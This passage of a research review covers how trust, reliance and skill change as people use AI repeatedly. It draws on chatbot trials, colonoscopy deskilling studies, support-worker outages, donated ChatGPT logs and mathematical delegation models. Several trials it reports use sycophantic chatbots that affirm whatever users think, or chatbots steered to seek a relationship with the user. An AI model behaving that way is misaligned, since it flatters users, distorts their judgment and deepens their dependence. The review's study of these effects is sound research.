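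In an earlier review, *AI-teaming* (2024), Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which trust in AI teammates tends to decline because people overestimate the AI at first, whereas trust in all-human teams builds over time. Their evidence for this is a 2020 review of trust in AI and a 2019 study of teams that included an autonomous agent, both older than the chatbots in the newer trials.

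Both can be right, partly because the tasks differ. In much of the research that Schmutz and colleagues review, people and an AI do a job together, such as operating a drone or playing a video game. When the AI does badly, so does the team, and everyone can see it. But someone who gets poor advice about a friendship may not realize it for months, if ever.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. For the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers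 count the two advisers as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. All five conversations took place in one sitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people remember an adviser's mistakes a week later.

Trust can also fall within a single session as people judge one AI output after another. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust declined over 15 items, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the experimental groups.

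The results also conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked people how competent and close the chatbot seemed, which is nearer to trust, while Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers, which is reliance. In *Tailored to you*, reported willingness to take the advice rose by only 0.08 points per session.

A simulator in which trust changes only when the user sees the AI succeed or fail could reproduce only some of these results. Many of the trust equations covered in a later section work this way. Such a simulator could reproduce the fall in reliance that Jones and colleagues found. But users rarely see a clear success or failure with relationship advice, so simulated trust would stay constant there and the simulator would miss the rise in perceived competence. To reproduce that rise, it would need another variable that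 grows with familiarity and is separate from reliance.

### What happens after the first week

Akbulut and colleagues fitted a straight line to each rating, so their slopes don't show whether the rise was slowing by day five. Longer trials give little reason to expect usefulness ratings to keep rising by 0.14 points a session, which would make them 2.7 points higher in the twentieth session than in the first.

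In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and keen to befriend the user. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, formal ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable.

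A developer who tested both versions on simulated users for one session would therefore overestimate how much more engaging people find the warm one.

Kirk and colleagues also asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.92 points per week, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. A simulator in which sadness rose steadily each week would match the average slope but misrepresent why sadness increased. If the trial had lasted another month, sadness in the simulator would have kept rising steadily, while people's reaction to losing the chatbot would presumably have come a month later.

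The trial's comparison group was another 1,506 people who had one conversation and took the final survey a month later. This helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of whatever else happened that month. For opinions about a chatbot, this group works better than one without AI, which would have nothing to rate.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 people, who either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot over three weeks or were in a group with no AI. Some of the chatbots were sycophantic, meaning that they affirmed whatever the user thought, while others were neutral or challenging. Only users' ratings of how understood they felt by the chatbot rose from session to session. These rose most with the sycophantic chatbot, even though none of the chatbots remembered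 earlier conversations. Other ratings, such as users' certainty after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and persisted, so a simulator should produce an early jump rather than a steady rise. Dropout was 15.7% among chatbot users and 10% in the group without AI. The group without AI took surveys only at the start and end, so its changes between those points can't be compared with those of the other groups.

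Participants' sense of being understood rose in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial but fell by 1.7 points per week in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the measure also included feeling connected to the chatbot. The trials also used different underlying models, and many of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics instead of their own lives. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so a simulator should have to match each result only under that trial's conditions.

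### Curves for a simulator to reproduce

A developer can give simulated users the same schedule, tasks and type of assistant as the people in these studies, ask them the same questions, and compare their curves with the human ones.

| Conditions to copy | Measure | Curve in people |
|---|---|---|
| Three fake-news sessions over four weeks, Rani and colleagues | Unaided accuracy at the start of the session | No gain; anything from level to 15 points down by week 4 |
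| The same sessions | Unaided accuracy on new items at the end of the session | Down 7.7 points every two weeks, almost all on fake items |
| The same sessions | Expressed agreement with the AI | Up from 20.9% to 28.5%, mostly by week 2 |
| Five daily conversations about relationships, Akbulut and colleagues | Perceived competence, usefulness and closeness | Up 0.14 to 0.15 scale points per session |
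| The same conversations | Appropriateness of replies | Flat |
| Five advised questions in one sitting, Jones and colleagues | How often the AI persuades the user | Depends on its past accuracy, but only if the user sees the correct answers |
| Twenty weekday conversations, Kirk and colleagues | Engagingness of warm and cold versions | Gap shrinks from 11 points to 4 |
| The same conversations | Helpfulness | Flat |
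| Twelve conversations about dilemmas, Ibrahim and colleagues | Feeling understood by the AI | Small rise, steepest with the sycophantic version |

This table lacks the most important curve for the insurance firm, which would track unaided skill at the practised task over several sessions in one group with AI and one without. The results from Rani and colleagues come closest, but simulated users could reproduce them either by growing tired of the study or by growing dependent on the chatbot.

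The developer should also use the same transition rule for every row. A simulated user that never changes produces only flat lines, so it would match the helpfulness and appropriateness curves by accident. Those matches should count only if the same simulator also rates the warm chatbot as less engaging by the twentieth session and the cold one as more engaging.

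## Evidence from clinics, workplaces and chat records

The longest trials described so far lasted four weeks, but professional skills take years to build and may take more than a month to fade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Experiments are unlikely to run for ten years, so researchers studying such long-term use have to rely on records of what happened outside experiments.

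Most of the experiments could not have detected deskilling, but records that go back to before the AI arrived sometimes can. It would appear as a negative value of

f(0, L, s_after) − f(0, L, s_before)

A drawback of records is that they mix any change in the person with the effects of other changes. An AI system is rarely the only thing that is new, since the patients, customers, workload and season may change in the same months.

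### Colonoscopies on days without AI

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for adenomas with a camera, and the usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. The centres used the system only on some days because they were taking part in a trial, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

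The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the days with and without AI would suggest that it added 2.9 points. But the rate on AI days was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' earlier rate, though that difference could be due to chance. The invented insurance analyst's uplift was misleading in the same way, because it grew partly as her unaided forecasts got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence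 in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had already been using AI.

The 25.3% figure is also evidence against lost skill as the only explanation. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If it had done that here, detection on the AI days should have been well above 28.4%, unless the doctors had become much worse. This AI may also have helped little, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

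### What else changed in those months

The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the fall in median age from 62 to 59 after the AI arrived should have lowered detection. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and the result hardly changed, with the odds of finding an adenoma still 31% lower. But the adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, and adds that the paper doesn't make clear how patients came to be in the later group.

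The number of diagnostic examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The extra patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have hurried.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Such data would help here, but shorter times alone wouldn't show whether AI was responsible. Doctors might have hurried because of the waiting list, or because they had got used to AI checking the screen too, which is one way AI could make them worse.

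The study had no control group of centres that went without AI over the same winter, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations for the fall in rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest, by 12.1 points at one of them. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by ordinary ones.

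Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas or advanced adenomas per examination. This objection is weaker than it looks, because adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost matching the 21% fall in the detection rate. The count varies more from patient to patient, so a similar proportional fall just missed significance. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% fall.

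Some doctors accept the result but dispute what it means. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors with a reliable detector may practise spotting growths less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this is safe only if hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time.

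The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but nobody knows how much of it came from the doctors. It therefore doesn't justify building a loss of 6 points every three months into a simulated doctor.

### After the AI has gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its complete removal. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

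| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the average for that phase mostly reflects the other four. After the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the gain from the first phase to the last almost vanished (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

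The experienced doctors showed no significant change. The uncertainty interval still allows a fall of roughly 5 points, so a smaller version of the Polish decline remains possible. The doctors also got no detectable benefit from the AI. They may not have relied on it, and removing it would then have little effect on their performance.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI when researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish fall may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether. That would fit Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation, that doctors become less motivated and less focused without the AI. If so, a simulator would need to lower the doctor's vigilance temporarily without reducing the underlying skill.

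The Norwegian trial can't confirm this, because it had no group without AI either. The inexperienced doctors began the last phase many months after the first, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving on examinations without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". The net result is reassuring, but the study can't show whether the doctors would have improved faster without AI.

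### Customer support during outages

The best-known evidence in the other direction is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that used the conversation to suggest replies and links to technical documents. Its developer had trained it partly on chats by the company's best performers. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

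Workers with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. These gains don't show that the workers learned anything, because they might just have been passing on the AI's answers.

The assistant sometimes crashed, for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test took the system down, and the share of chats without any suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Workers didn't choose when outages happened and still had to answer customers, so each outage tested what they could do without the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during outages with their length before workers got the assistant.

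Chats were 10% to 15% shorter with the assistant working than before it arrived, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the outage estimates are noisy and that customers may have brought different problems at those times, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people were faster without help.

The pattern over time is more informative. Workers who lost the assistant three months after getting it were much faster than they had been originally, but those who lost it after one month were not. An unusual mix of customers during outages could make every estimate too large, but it wouldn't obviously make the gain grow with exposure. Only workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month showed this gain, while those who mostly ignored the assistant were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

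The outage analysis measures only how long chats lasted, because the company had no chat-by-chat record of which problems were solved. A worker without suggestions might finish sooner by giving a less complete answer. Workers also chose whether to follow the suggestions, and those who did may have been keener to learn. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, rates the outage evidence as suggestive compared with a randomised long-term test, which seems right.

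### Why the doctors and the support workers differed

| | Polish doctors | Norwegian inexperienced doctors | Support workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 27.6 years on average | 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | Mixed; newest and least skilled gained most |
| What the AI showed | Where to look | Where to look | What to write, and which document to read |
| Unaided practice while they had AI | 47% of examinations | None in the trial's AI phase | 30–40% of chats came without suggestions |
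| Unaided performance later | Down 6.0 points | No detectable change | Shorter chats after about three months |

Lack of practice doesn't explain the differences well. The Polish doctors did almost half their examinations without AI and still got worse, while the Norwegians did none without it during the AI phase and showed no clear loss afterwards. A transition rule that takes away a little skill for each assisted task would predict the reverse. However, a doctor using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen, so assisted examinations may count as practice too.

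Experience probably affects how much people learn from AI. A new support worker has a lot to learn from the company's best performers, whereas a doctor with 27 years of experience has little to learn from a marker on a screen. But inexperience alone wasn't enough to produce lasting learning, since the Norwegian beginners found more polyps with the AI but showed no clear improvement when they worked without it.

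The remaining explanation is what the AI showed people. A marker around a polyp identifies that polyp but doesn't teach a doctor how to search for the next one. A support worker can reuse a suggested reply, such as a question that narrows down the fault, with later customers. The worker also sees within minutes how the customer reacts, while a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation for why the support workers seemed to learn and pupils who copied maths answers did not. He calls it a hypothesis because no study has randomly varied what people must do with the advice.

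To match all three groups, a simulator's transition rule would probably need to account for how skilled the user already was, whether the help contained a reusable method, and whether the user saw the outcome.

### Three years of donated chats

Most people who use AI leave a chat history, but no performance measure such as a detection rate or a chat timer. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data-protection law and donate them. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, holds 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and the average donor had been active for 714 days. Most donors were not thinking about researchers when they typed, which is an advantage over any trial.

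| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Range of topics per person (Shannon index) | About 1.0 in May 2024 | 1.7 by mid-2025 |
| Donors who disclosed personal data in a given month | 60–70% | Over 90% |
| Donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | About 40% in May 2024 | Nearly 70% by mid-2025 |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | About 11% | Almost 50% |

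The Shannon index rises when someone spreads their conversations more evenly over more topics. If Karnam and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is common, the change is equivalent to going from about three equally frequent topics to between five and six.

The figures in the second and third rows count anyone who did something at least once in a month. Someone who sends twice as many messages has more chances to mention their health, even if they are no more open than before. The donors' average share of companion messages is less affected by message volume, and it rose less, from 5.7% to 9.1%. GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of labels for personal data and 75% of labels for whether users followed suggestions. This agreement is high enough to detect a large trend but not to estimate a precise rate.

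### New users and new versions

Many of these curves turn upwards after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o with better voice features. Karnam and colleagues found that ChatGPT's own use of human-like language, such as saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to about 60% of messages. Users' human-like treatment of ChatGPT stayed between 20% and 30% throughout. Part of the rise in users following suggestions, from 11% to almost 50%, must also reflect the model making more suggestions, since users can't follow ones it doesn't make.

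The difficulty is partly arithmetical. For any message,

calendar month = month the person started + months of use

The calendar month determines which version of ChatGPT a person had. If everyone had started in January 2023, their eighteenth month of use would fall in mid-2024, and nobody could separate the effect of experience from that of GPT-4o. Comparing newcomers with veterans in the same month holds the product constant, but people who signed up in the first weeks may differ from those who waited two years. Steady trends across months of use, calendar month and sign-up date can't be separated without an added assumption, however many chats people donate.

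Brynjolfsson and colleagues could partly check whether updates to the assistant explained the change they saw, because the company gave workers access at different times. Workers who started with a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one, so updates probably don't account for much of the change. The equivalent check on InVivoGPT would compare the first months of people who joined before and after GPT-4o.

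A simulated user fitted to InVivoGPT without such a check would reproduce the effects of the product's history as if they were general human behavior. After 18 months with any assistant, it would become more open and more likely to follow suggestions, even if that assistant had never made any.

### What a chat log leaves out

Chat logs record people only while they are using the AI. K in the centaur formula is therefore always above zero, so the logs never contain f(0, L, s), the quantity that learning and deskilling change.

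Suppose the insurance analyst asked for help with seasonal claims every week in spring and has not asked since July. She may have learned the method, switched to another assistant, passed the job to a colleague or stopped adjusting for the season. If she instead asked more often, she may be losing the skill or taking on harder forecasts. The log doesn't show which explanation is correct. It also can't establish that she relied fully on the answers, because it doesn't record whether she checked them before using them. Trust is even harder to infer. People may disclose more because they trust ChatGPT more, or because they can't write an email about a sick relative without mentioning the illness.

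Logs are still useful for modelling a simulated user's behaviour. They record the time between sessions (dₜ in the transition rule), how long people stay, which tasks they bring and how quickly they bring new ones. A developer could give a simulator someone's first six months of chats and test whether it predicts the seventh. With InVivoGPT, other developers can only try to match the published curves, because Karnam and colleagues do not share the chat histories and will delete them within three years of finishing the project.

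A developer needs records of the work as well as the chats to fit the part of the rule that governs skill. The hospitals and the software company had records of the work because they measured every examination and every conversation, whether or not the AI was on. The insurance firm could do the same by scoring each forecast against the claims that later came in. It could also give analysts access to the assistant in random order over several months and switch it off on randomly chosen Mondays.

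Having the analysts work without the AI on single Mondays would show whether their forecasts get worse, as the Polish doctors' performance seemed to without AI. Having them work without it for four Mondays in a row would help separate the two explanations for the doctors' result. Analysts who had only stopped paying attention should recover within the first week or two, while those who had lost the method would need to learn it again.

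## Mathematical models of skill and reliance changing together

Wu, Belem and colleagues fitted a transition rule to people solving puzzles, but their rule covers a single step and treats each person's habit of asking for help as fixed. Over two months, that habit changes too. The insurance analyst will hand over more forecasts if the assistant does them better than she can, and the fewer she does herself, the longer the assistant will remain better at them. In 2025 and 2026, computer scientists and management researchers published several sets of equations describing how AI help and human skill affect each other. Each set is a minimal simulated user, with a user state and a transition rule but no ability to hold a conversation. The researchers also wrote deskilling into most of them.

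### Two equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a user with two numbers. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided work. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks the user hands to the AI, which has a fixed skill a on the same scale. Each session contains many similar tasks, and a teacher or manager grades all of them. The loss on a task is the squared distance from perfect work, so the average loss in a session is

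L = (1 − p)(1 − θ)² + p(1 − a)²

Tasks that people do alone improve their skill. The further they are from perfect, the more they learn from their mistakes, so this gain is proportional to 1 − θ. Tasks they delegate let their skill drift down towards zero, in proportion to θ and to a constant Δ. (In this section, Δ is the strength of decay, not the gap between two groups.) The gain counts for the share of tasks done alone and the decay for the share delegated:

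change in θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for its mathematical properties and don't claim that human learning takes exactly this form.

Delegation follows results:

change in p = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

The square brackets contain the user's own loss minus the AI's, so delegation rises while the AI does better work and falls while the user does. The parameter κ sets how fast it changes. These users can lose skill without being lazy or careless, because they shift work to whichever of the two does it better and ignore the effect on their own ability.

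If p never changed, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegated 30% of tasks would end at 0.54, and someone who always delegated 10% would end at 0.82.

When delegation can change, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the user reaches full skill and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0). In the other, the user delegates everything and has no skill left (θ = 0, p = 1). Between them lies a saddle point, where neither number changes but almost any small push sends the user towards one outcome or the other:

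θ = a, p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve through the saddle point separates the two outcomes. Anyone who starts above the curve, which means delegating more than the threshold for their level of skill, ends up with no skill. The curve rises with skill, so experts can delegate more than beginners without this happening.

### Two people who start with the same skill

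The paper's default values are a = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2, which put the saddle point at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. Suppose two analysts start with a skill of 0.4, one delegating 30% of her tasks and the other 10%. The table follows them for eight sessions by adding the change from each equation once per session. It also includes a third analyst who starts with the same skill and has no AI. These numbers illustrate the equations and aren't measurements of real people.

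| Session | Heavier delegator: skill / share delegated / loss | Lighter delegator: skill / share delegated / loss | No AI: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 / 30% / 0.327 | 0.40 / 10% / 0.349 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.44 / 37% / 0.288 | 0.51 / 13% / 0.241 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 41% / 0.282 | 0.58 / 13% / 0.183 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.44 / 45% / 0.286 | 0.64 / 10% / 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.39 / 57% / 0.305 | 0.73 / 4% / 0.082 | 0.032 |
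| 8 | 0.29 / 78% / 0.305 | 0.80 / 1% / 0.041 | 0.018 |

In the first session, the heavier delegator does best and the analyst without AI does worst. From the second session on, the order is reversed. The heavier delegator's skill peaks at 0.45 and then falls, while the lighter delegator overtakes the AI in the second session and soon delegates less. Smaller time steps lower the peak slightly, to 0.43, but don't change where either delegator ends up.

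The heavier delegator's finished work improves between session 1 and session 8, with its loss falling from 0.327 to 0.305. Over the same period, the loss she would have if she worked alone rises from 0.36 to 0.50. Her uplift from the AI grows about sixfold, mostly because she has become worse at working without it.

Her skill falls because her habit changes. If she had kept delegating 30%, her skill would have risen to 0.54. A simulated user with changing skill but fixed reliance would therefore improve in this case and not show the later decline.

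### Why a better AI can leave people less skilled

Users start to delegate less only once they do better work than the AI. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the lighter delegator outperforms it after one session. If the AI's skill is 0.8, she has to improve much more to outperform it, and she delegates more and more in the meantime. With a = 0.8, the same equations show her skill peaking at 0.56 in session 4 and dropping to 0.27 by session 8, when she delegates 96% of her work.

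For the first four sessions, her work with the better AI is better than it would have been with the weaker one. From the fifth session on it is worse, because with the weaker AI she would have gone on to surpass it. Huang and Vishnoi prove the general version of this result. Raising *a* never moves the boundary up, so it can enlarge but never shrink the set of starting points that lead to low skill.

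How much this matters depends on how good the AI is and whether people will ever have to work without it. Delegating everything to an AI with a skill of 0.95 leaves a loss of only 0.0025, which many employers would accept. But when the AI is down, someone with no skill left has a loss of 1.

Making the AI slightly less attractive can change the outcome. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty λ to each delegated task, which could represent a delay or a rule that users must attempt the task first. With the default values, a λ of 0.11 makes delegating look no better than working alone to someone with a skill of 0.4. The heavier delegator would then delegate less as soon as her skill began to rise, and would end up with high skill.

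### Working less hard with AI help

In this model, people delegate because the AI does better work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) instead models how much effort workers choose to put in. A worker's output depends on effort plus a contribution from skill and AI help. Workers stop adding effort when a little more is no longer worth the trouble. With more AI help, they reach that point sooner and so put in less effort.

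For a worker whose skill is fixed, more AI help never lowers output. But in this model, workers move between skill levels. Effort makes moving up more likely, while moves down happen at a constant rate. More AI help therefore shifts workers towards lower levels, and average output can fall even though workers at every level produce at least as much as before. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

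In an invented example with two skill levels, skill contributes 0 units of input for low-skilled workers and 8 for high-skilled workers, and AI help and effort add to that. Each of the first 10 units of input produces one unit of output, and each later unit produces half. Each unit of effort offsets 0.8 units of output, so nobody adds effort once total input reaches 10. Low-skilled workers become high-skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and high-skilled workers become low-skilled at a rate of 10.

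| AI help | Effort of low-skilled workers | Share of workers who are high-skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 45% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 34% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 10.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 1% | 12.5 |

As AI help increases, output rises, falls and rises again. It falls while AI help replaces the last of the effort that turned low-skilled workers into high-skilled ones. Once nobody is making an effort, there is almost no skill left to lose, so more help only raises output. Aouad and colleagues prove that output can fall only if skills fade quickly enough and the number of skilled workers responds to AI help more strongly than output does. They expect this fall for new or advanced skills, but not for basic ones that people rarely forget.

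They also find that a more reliable AI can lower output even when workers' skill doesn't change. Suppose an AI either does the whole job or fails completely, and workers must choose how hard to work before they know which. In one of the paper's simplest cases, with effort costing half of what it produces, an unskilled worker does the whole job if the AI works 40% of the time. If the AI works 60% of the time, the worker makes no effort, and expected output drops from 100% to 60%.

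When more skilled workers are also better at spotting the AI's failures, the population can split into two groups. Skilled workers notice when they need to step in, and the practice keeps them skilled. Less skilled workers trust the AI and make less effort, so their skill doesn't improve. A developer who simulated only an average user would miss both groups.

### When the employer decides

Workers often can't choose how much of a job the AI does. In the model of Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, the firm chooses. It sets a level of engagement, h, from 0 (the AI works alone) to 1 (the worker is fully involved). The AI works with skill α but fails with probability π, and then the worker has to do the job unaided. For workers less skilled than the AI,

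sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − sₜ)

Here γ is the rate at which skill declines while the AI does the work, and φ is the rate at which people learn from being involved. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, because they need both good examples and practice at taking over.

Skill stays level when the worker's engagement, h, equals γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate. At the values used in the paper's figures, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the required engagement is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs the worker's skill less often but has to give up more of the AI's output to preserve that skill.

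If workers can't leave, the firm invests in their skill only so that someone can take over when the AI fails. It involves its least skilled workers most, because they learn more from each hour and their wages rise less as they improve. If workers can move to a rival that pays the same wages, firms also compete by offering jobs that build skill. Extra skill is worth most to people who already have a lot of it, and the firm loses less output by involving them. Firms can therefore shift investment to the most skilled of the workers still below the AI's level.

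### An assistant that teaches

An assistant can also influence what people learn by choosing what to show them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that recommends medical tests to a doctor, who then interprets the results and makes the prediction. The algorithm has the correct weight for each test. The doctor starts with some wrong weights and corrects a test's weight only by using that test and then seeing the true outcome.

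In the paper's example, the true weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each hidden test adds the square of its true weight to the expected loss, and each test shown adds the square of the doctor's error in weighting it. Hiding only the first test gives a loss of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.25 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore hide the most informative test, because the doctor would give it too much weight.

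Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Hiding the first test gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns to read the hidden test. Over three patients, the total loss is 0.2525 if all the tests are shown and 0.2725 if the first is hidden. With a simulated doctor who never learned, the algorithm that shows all three tests would look worse for every patient, and the developer would wrongly choose the one that hides the first test.

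Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can do as well as possible by recommending the same set of tests for every patient. That set is more informative when the algorithm gives more weight to later patients or when the doctor learns faster. But the proof requires the test results to be unrelated, which is rarely true in medicine.

Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, drop that requirement. In their model, the doctor estimates the results of any missing tests from the available ones and gives those estimates weight too, so a wrong weight does harm even when the doctor never orders the test. They prove that always using the same set of tests can then perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy, which varies the tests at first and later commits to one set. In their two-test example, if each use of a test halves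 the doctor's error and each patient counts 99% as much as the one before, the algorithm should alternate between the tests once their correlation exceeds about 0.12. Their experiments used synthetic data, so they tested the algorithm but not whether doctors learn this way.

### Who loses skill, and how fast

| Model | What raises skill | What lowers skill | Who decides what the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
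| Huang and Vishnoi | Doing tasks alone | Delegating tasks | The user, by comparing results |
| Aouad and colleagues | Effort | Decay at a constant rate | The user, by weighing output against effort |
| Singh and colleagues | Being involved, especially when the AI sometimes fails | Leaving the work to the AI | The employer |
| Noti and colleagues; Guan and colleagues | Using a test and seeing the outcome | Nothing | The algorithm, which picks the tests |

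The models differ on who loses the most skill. In Singh and colleagues' equation, workers lose skill in proportion to how far they are below the AI's level, so the weakest lose the most and anyone at or above that level loses none. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a user who delegates everything loses skill fastest at θ = 2/3, and experts lose skill too. Among the Polish colonoscopy centres, detection rates fell most where they had been highest. This pattern fits Singh and colleagues' equation poorly, but regression to the mean could also explain the pattern.

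Skill decays very fast with Huang and Vishnoi's default values. An expert with a skill of 0.95 who delegated everything would fall to 0.36 in three sessions. If a session is a week, this is hard to believe. Treating each session as a year would slow the decay, but it would slow learning equally, and a beginner who practised alone would then need seven years to get from 0.40 to 0.87. The important quantity is the ratio between the speeds of decay and learning, and the paper has no human data to estimate it from.

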